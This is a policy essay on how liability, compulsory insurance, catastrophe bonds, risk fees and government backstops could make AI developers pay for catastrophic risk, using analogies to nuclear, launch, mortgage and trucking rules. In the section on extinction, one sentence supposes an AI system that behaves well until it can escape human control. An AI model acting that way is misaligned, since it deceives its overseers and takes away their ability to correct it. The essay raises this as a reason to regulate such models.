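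AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top, which makes a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers paid about $10m each, they could support $350m to $500m of collateral. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would raise or lower its coupon.

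Suppose the developer in the release example issued $5bn of bonds that paid victims only after the catastrophe, on top of what they received from the developer's own assets. If investors required a coupon equal to their expected loss plus five times that loss, the developer would pay $30m a year without the safeguard and $15m with it. The $15m saving would raise the safeguard's value to the developer from $125m to $140m. At the same rates, the developer would have to issue about $58bn of bonds before the safeguard was worth buying.

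A bond can also weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If the $5bn covered part of the damages for the severe harm and the coupon were fixed, the safeguard would be worth only $75m to the developer.

Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would know much less than the developer about the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone would still have to measure the risk before selling a bond, which is expensive. It also notes that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. AI bonds are at a further disadvantage because a disaster would probably also hurt AI stocks, so investors could lose money on both at once.

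AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act has limited the liability of US nuclear power companies since 1957. Each reactor site must carry $500m of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total for the two layers at $15.5bn, or about $16.3bn with a 5% surcharge. The owners are not liable for anything above that. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not say where the money would come from.

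The system makes it easier for victims to get paid. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defenses. When the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers already had money available for their living expenses. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs for the accident, well within the first layer.

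Payment for a much larger accident would be slower, because owners would pay at most $24.7m per reactor each year. Collecting the full second layer could take more than six years. The ceiling might also be too low. The Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, while US owners would owe at most $47.8bn for a similar accident.

The Act does little to make an owner pay for its own carelessness. If an accident at a one-reactor plant caused $90bn of damage, the owner would pay about $166m toward the shared layer, or 0.2% of the damage, the same amount as every other reactor's owner. It would also lose its plant and perhaps its business. But as the economist Anthony Heyes wrote in Regulation magazine (2002), these losses would be far smaller than the cost of the worst accidents, so the government's safety inspectors have to make up for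 the missing incentive.

Other owners have a reason to help, since they would share the bill and the damage to the industry's reputation. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and usually keeps its findings private. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that this led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

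The cap is also a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against larger accidents or bear the risk themselves. Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at up to $33m per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In 1998, Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that estimate and got a figure about a tenth as large. Both pairs of researchers inferred the risk of huge accidents from the premiums for smaller ones, as if insurers knew the true odds. Heyes later called the problem one of "symmetric ignorance" and said that neither estimate was reliable.

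The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies of accident risk to put the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008. It described an accident that would cause $500bn of damage and occur about three times in 100 million years. Multiplying the damage by that frequency gives $15,000 a year, so the published explanation does not account for the estimate. Even after decades of experience with reactors, the highest estimate of the subsidy is more than 50 times the lowest. A fee for AI catastrophes could easily be as uncertain.

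If five AI developers copied the nuclear system, each would carry $500m of insurance and promise to pay up to $5bn toward any one accident. The developer at fault would pay $1.9bn of the severe harm above its insurance, and $5bn of the catastrophe. Even if its insurer priced the risk perfectly, the safeguard would be worth about $27m to that developer, compared with $125m under ordinary liability. The five developers together would gain $113m from the safeguard, much less than its $300m cost.

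Trout nevertheless sees the nuclear system as a model for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and victims could not sue anyone else. Developers would have to carry insurance, and a cap on liability would keep it affordable. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200bn would mainly lead developers to do less, but society benefits from that if an AI model's expected harm exceeds its benefits. In the release example, a $200bn cap also makes the safeguard worth only $200m to the developer, even if perfectly priced insurance covers liability beyond the developer's assets.

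Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Engineers also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can require it. Weil thinks no regulator could write equivalent rules for the most advanced AI, short of a global ban on models above a certain level of capability.

### Rocket launches

US rules base the insurance required for a rocket launch on an estimate of the damage it could do, called the "maximum probable loss" (eCFR). For harm to the public, this covers losses with at least a one-in-10-million chance of happening. The Federal Aviation Administration has made the estimate by calculating how many people falling debris would probably hit and adding casualties from fires and collapsing buildings. It counted $3m for each casualty, then added property damage (FAA, 2021).

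A company that launches away from populated areas can therefore need less insurance. But the rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, caps the requirement at $500m or the most cover available at a reasonable price, whichever is lower. Zafar reports in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* that SpaceX had to carry $500m of cover for the ninth test flight of its Starship rocket. At that cap, making the rocket safer reduces the required cover only if the estimated loss falls below $500m.

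Under the law, the government pays claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5bn plus inflation since 1989, if Congress supplies the money (PolicyRisk, *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*). An advisory committee, SpARC, has recommended counting only losses with at least a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, which would reduce the insurance some companies must carry and leave more of the rare losses to the government or to victims.

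If AI developers faced the same rules, the catastrophe in the release example would easily count as probable, since its chance is one in 1,000. The maximum probable loss would be $1,000bn, but the developer would have to insure only $500m. The launch rules mainly illustrate how a regulator can turn a danger into a dollar figure before an accident, although estimating where debris will fall is much easier than predicting how people will misuse a model.

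### Government backstops

Some governments promise in advance to pay part of the losses beyond what private insurers will cover. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, the minimum layers are €700m from private insurance, €500m from the national government and €300m from the member countries together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

A backstop can prevent a disaster from spreading through the economy. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer get the insurance their lenders required, which grounded planes and stopped major construction projects. Congress then created a federal program to share insurers' losses from future attacks, and insurers returned to the market. But Trout and colleagues describe the program as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

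A government backstop for AI would affect developers' care mainly through its price and conditions. If the government promised, free of charge, to pay the $950bn that victims of the catastrophe could not collect, the safeguard would still be worth $125m to the developer. A risk-based fee would raise that value to $600m. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could also require security measures in return for the promise, and give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models can help people build weapons.

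### When nobody is left to collect

Human extinction is the clearest case where liability fails, because no one would be left to sue, award damages or pay them. Investors in a catastrophe bond wouldn't charge for the risk either, since losing their collateral wouldn't matter to them if they were dead. The people who run a developer have a personal reason to be careful because they would die too, but their own lives are a tiny part of what would be lost.

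Punitive damages could still charge a developer for the risk of extinction if smaller accidents came first. In Weil's example, a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and its developer would owe a millionth of the value of everything that would be lost. If each death counts as $5m, the amount the Congressional Budget Office assumed for nuclear accidents, eight billion deaths come to $40 quadrillion. A millionth of that is $40bn, without counting future generations. But a system that behaved well until it could escape human control might cause no smaller accident first, and then no court would award the damages.

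Setting a fee requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though it doesn't require a warning. If the probability of extinction were one in 100 million, the fee would be $400m, which a large developer could easily pay. At one in a million it would be $40bn, and at one in 10,000 it would be $4 trillion, which would amount to a ban. Experts could reasonably disagree across this whole range about a model unlike any before it.

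This is the main argument for regulating such models directly. A government could block a release until the developer shows that the risk is below a set limit, much as the FDA requires evidence before a drug goes on sale. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI, but accepts that approval rules may be necessary if warnings turn out to be unlikely.

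A defender of fees can reply that a regulator also needs to estimate a model's risk to decide whether it is below a limit. A regulator that mistakes a 1% risk for 0.1% may wrongly approve the model, just as it would undercharge for it. Setting a fee requires only the estimate, while writing detailed safety rules also requires knowing which safeguards work. The government could start the fee at the top of the experts' range and lower it as the developer produced evidence, so that the developer would pay more while the risk was uncertain.

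That reply is persuasive for disasters that society would survive, because the government could raise the fee if losses showed that it was too low. After extinction, no one could correct the fee or use the money. A developer that expected enormous profits might also pay even a very high fee and release the model anyway. For the risk of extinction, limiting what developers may release is therefore safer than charging them.

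## How do the pieces fit together, and how can one check that the exposure lasts?

Most of these instruments affect only one layer of a loss, so lawmakers would need to combine several. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody could insure.

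The table collects the results for the release example, in which a $300m safeguard prevents $600m of expected harm. Except where noted, the developer has $50bn of assets and no insurance, and victims always win.

| Instrument | Value of the safeguard to the developer | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield for meeting a lower standard | $0 | No |
| $1bn cap, or release through a $1bn subsidiary | $10.5m | No |
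| Liability, if victims win a quarter of the time | $31m | No |
| Liability, with the first section's policy at a fixed premium | $85m | No |
| Liability alone | $125m | No |
| Liability shared by five developers | $125m ($225m to all five) | No |
| $2bn of compulsory, risk-priced cover | $126m | No |
| $5bn of catastrophe bonds | $140m | No |
| $100bn of compulsory, risk-priced cover | $175m | No |
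| $1bn cap, lost if the developer skips the safeguard | $239.5m | No |
| Negligence, if courts require the safeguard | $250m | No |
| $350bn of compulsory, risk-priced cover | $300m | Breaks even |
| Punitive damages for the uncollectable risk | $525m | Yes |
| Yearly fee for the uncollectable risk | $600m | Yes |

Only the last two clearly work, because five sixths of the harm that the safeguard prevents comes from the catastrophe. Ordinary liability still matters for smaller harms. Suppose a $60m monitoring system would halve the chance of the severe harm but not of the catastrophe, preventing $100m of expected damage. The developer would buy it if victims always won their claims. If they won only a quarter of the time, the system would save the developer just $25m, so it would not buy it. A fee for catastrophe damage would not change that decision, because the system does not make a catastrophe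 less likely. The developer therefore needs to face both claims that victims can win and a charge for the risk of catastrophe.

Some instruments cancel each other out. If a $1bn cap applied to punitive damages, the safeguard's value would fall from $525m to $10.5m. A fee can work alongside a cap only if it covers all the harm above the cap. If officials charged only for harm beyond the developer's $50bn, nobody would pay for the harm between $1bn and $50bn. The developer would still buy the safeguard, which would be worth $485.5m to it, but the monitoring system would be worth only $10m.

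A liability shield weakens a risk-priced premium, because an insurer charges only for damages that its customer might owe. With $100bn of compulsory cover, a presumption of due care that halved victims' chance of winning would cut the safeguard's value from $175m to $87.5m. Under a full shield, the insurer would expect no claims, so there would be no premium to discount.

### Three developers

Suppose a start-up has $20m of assets and a 2% chance of causing $70m of harm. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents $700,000 of expected harm but saves the start-up only $200,000, because it cannot lose more than its assets. For the same reason, uncapped liability and punitive damages would not strengthen its incentive. If the law made it buy $50m of cover for losses above its assets, and the premium perfectly reflected risk, the safeguard would also cut the premium by $500,000. An insurer that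 could not price the safeguard could instead make it a condition of cover.

The owners will probably want to insure the first $20m as well, because losing it would close the company. Full cover for that layer at a fixed premium would remove their own reason to take care. With a $2m deductible, the safeguard would save them $20,000 on their own share of the loss, so nearly all of their incentive to use it would have to come from the premium or the conditions of cover.

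A listed company with $100bn in cash could pay for the severe harm ten times over. To keep it exposed to that harm, victims need to have claims they can win, and its parent company needs to be liable for any subsidiary that releases the model. A compulsory $100m policy would be wasted, because it would cover only 1% of the severe harm. For the catastrophe, a fee on the $900bn the company could not pay would make the safeguard worth $450m, even if the company expected to win every lawsuit. A liability cap would be most harmful at this company, because it would excuse damages the company could afford.

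The third developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can keep a copy, so the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. Discounts for monitoring and fast shutdown would have no effect. A higher premium the following year might affect the next release, but not this one.

Yearly insurance can also run out while people are still using the model. As Trout explains, an occurrence policy covers incidents that happen during the policy period, even if the claim comes later, while a claims-made policy covers only claims made during the period. Neither would cover an attack that happened after the developer stopped renewing.

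The developer should therefore pay at release for all the years in which the model could do harm. Suppose the yearly risk in the release example lasted five years. The fee for uncollectable harm would be $4.75bn without the safeguard. The safeguard would cut the fee by about $2.4bn if it lasted all five years, but should cut it by only $475m if users could remove it after one year. A bond that stayed in place for the same five years could cover smaller harms. A safe harbor based on tests of the original model would conflict with this pricing, because it could excuse the developer for harm from copies whose safeguards users had removed.

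### How exposure leaks away

A developer can undo a deductible by insuring it elsewhere. Suppose the developer from the first section buys a second policy, at a fixed premium, that pays the first policy's $1bn deductible and $1bn of coinsurance. The developer's own payment for the severe harm falls from $6bn to $4bn, and the $300m safeguard's value falls from $85m to $65m.

US financial regulators have a rule against this kind of leak. Before the 2008 crisis, firms bundled mortgages into securities and sold them, so they lost little when borrowers defaulted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms that assemble these securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk on many of them. The rule in eCFR's *Allocation of risk retention to an originator* also bars a firm and its affiliates from hedging that share, or from borrowing against it unless the lender can also claim their other assets.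 For most loans, the hedging ban lasts until at least two years have passed and the unpaid balance has fallen to a third of the original amount.

The rule seems to have made lending safer. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) compared commercial mortgages under the rule with exempt ones. Loans under the rule were 3.6 percentage points smaller relative to the property's value, and fewer ran into trouble than otherwise similar loans. Borrowers paid about 0.47 percentage points more interest, though other studies disagree about the effect on rates. *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) found that investors accepted lower returns when the retained share consisted only of the first losses, much like a deductible. Neither study separates the effect of the hedging ban from that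 of the 5% requirement.

A developer that insures itself through a captive stays exposed while it is solvent, but the cover may disappear when the developer fails. Suppose a developer and an outside insurer each have a 5% chance of failing. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. With a captive, that chance could be as high as 5%.

Auditors found this weakness at US hazardous waste sites, whose owners must show that they can pay to close them safely. EPA Office of Inspector General's *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001) describes a captive that had a large part of its assets in money owed by its own parent. A policy from an outside insurer was not always a safeguard, because the insurer could pass the risk back to the owner's captive, a practice called fronting. State officials did not know whether the sites in the audit used fronting.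 Virginia had banned owners from using captives to show they could pay for closure, and Trout would likewise ban captives for covering AI catastrophes.

Companies that promise to pay from their own funds need checking too. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Significant Data Quality Deficiencies Impede EPA’s Ability to Ensure Companies Can Pay* (2016) examined records of $9.1bn in self-insured cleanup costs. Promises covering $577m had expired, and more than $6bn was insufficient or undocumented. EPA Office of Inspector General (2017) recommended studying the cost of making companies disclose all their self-insured environmental liabilities. Without that disclosure, a company could count the same assets toward several obligations.

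Contracts can raise or lower a developer's exposure. If a supplier promised to pay $2bn of the developer's damages for the severe harm, the safeguard would be worth $20m less to the developer. Indemnities the developer gives its customers, such as the uncapped ones Anthropic has disclosed, raise its exposure. But after a disaster, those customers would compete with other victims for the developer's assets.

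A company can also move its assets before anyone sues. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* warned in 2005 that polluters may have few assets left by the time they file for bankruptcy. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 to make businesses that handle hazardous substances prove they could pay for cleanups, but by 2005 the agency had not done so. A simpler method is to start again under a new name. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, owners of trucking firms often do this, and their new firms are known as "chameleon carriers." An AI rule could require developers to keep a fixed amount of assets within victims' reach, and link a new company to its founders' earlier ones.

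Required cover can also become too small for the harm it is meant to cover. US trucking companies that carry general freight between states must have $750,000 of cover. That minimum has applied since January 1985, according to the federal trucking regulator (FMCSA, 2026). Adjusted for inflation, it would be about $2.2m, and adjusted for medical costs, more than $3.7m, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking’s multi-million dollar insurance gap*. It now covers less than 1.5% of the median award in the largest cases. A rich company would pay the rest itself, but a small one would leave the victims to bear the loss.

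Nuclear law avoids some of this by adjusting reactor owners' shared contributions for inflation at least every five years (NRC, 2023). It also ties each site's own insurance to the most that insurers offer on reasonable terms, which is why NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised the requirement from $450m to $500m in 2024. AI risks could grow much faster than prices. If the possible harm doubled every year, cover that matched it at release would pay for only a quarter of it two years later. Lawmakers could therefore tie the required cover to a model's use and capabilities.

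### What managers stand to lose

The people who run a company may not share its exposure. Suppose a manager would lose $20m of deferred pay after either disaster in the release example. The safeguard halves the chance of each disaster, which reduces the manager's expected loss by $210,000. If skipping the safeguard raised this year's bonus by more than $210,000, the manager would gain on average by skipping it.

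Nineteenth-century New England provides good evidence that bankers take more risk when they have less of their own wealth to lose. Bank presidents owned many of their banks' shares, and if a bank failed, its shareholders could lose twice what they had invested. When states began letting newly married women keep their own property, presidents who married after the change had less family wealth at risk. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2019), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found that these presidents' banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of 1873–78. The effect was stronger when the wife was richer. Limiting bankers' liability did not lead local manufacturers to adopt more steam power, so the extra risk had no visible benefit by that measure.

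The effects of modern pay rules are less clear. British banks must defer bonuses for three to seven years and can take them back for seven to ten. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, argue that such rules can backfire, because shareholders who want risk can respond by changing salaries or the size of bonuses. In their model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only for employees with attractive outside offers, and very long deferral always increases it. They would first make shareholders put more of their own money at risk. Leading AI researchers probably have such offers, but it makes sense to start with the owners of AI developers too, because deferring pay will achieve little if the owners do not pay for the harm.

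Banks adjusted pay in this way when a European rule limited bonuses relative to salaries. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris studied six large British banks under the rule from 2014 to 2019. The banks moved pay from bonuses to salaries, and total pay grew no more slowly. Britain dropped the limit in 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) reports no significant rise in the risk of extreme losses afterward, although banks borrowed more. Limiting bonuses therefore looks like a weak way to prevent disasters.

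Managers can also insure against losing their pay. US rules make listed companies recover executive pay awarded in error. According to The D&O Diary's *Insurance Implications of the SEC’s New Compensation Clawback Rules* (2022), a company may not insure or reimburse its executives for the loss, but the executives can buy policies with their own money. A similar rule for AI developers would have to ban these personal policies too to keep managers fully exposed.

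### What to ask for every year

A regulator or insurer could check for these leaks by requesting a few documents each year and calculating one main figure from each.

| Documents | Figure to calculate |
|---|---|
| All insurance and reinsurance contracts, including side agreements | The developer's own payment for a $10bn loss |
| The captive's accounts, leaving out loans to its parent | Cover that would survive the developer's bankruptcy |
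| Premium quotes with and without each main safeguard | The share of the insurer's saving that the developer receives |
| Indemnities with customers and suppliers | Damages that others would pay, minus those the developer would owe them |
| Group accounts, secured loans, dividends and asset transfers | Assets that victims could reach |
| Data on model use, capabilities and estimated losses | Required cover as a share of the largest plausible loss |
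| Incident reports, claims and settlements | The share of known harm that victims recovered |
| Managers' pay contracts and personal insurance | Pay lost after a disaster, compared with the bonus for a release |

For a developer that publishes weights, the regulator should also ask when each bond and policy expires. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that a developer may advertise its insurance as proof of safety. It could do so even if the insurer checked very little, so the insurer's inspection reports would also help.

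Suppose the first section's policy is meant to leave the developer paying $6bn of the severe harm. An auditor who reads the developer's contracts finds a second policy that would pay $2bn of this and a supplier's indemnity that would pay $1bn, so the developer would pay only $3bn. If past claims suggest that victims win half the time, the developer's exposure share for that harm is 15% instead of 60%. Halving the chance of the harm is then worth $15m to the developer, down from $60m.

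The regulator would need legal power to demand these documents. Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* reports that FMCSA could not properly assess the trucking insurance minimum because it failed to get detailed claims data from insurers, either under existing law or by asking. The regulator would also need insurers to notify it directly when a policy ends. In the 2001 audit of waste sites, a state official said that some owners had canceled their policies and that neither they nor their insurers had told the state.
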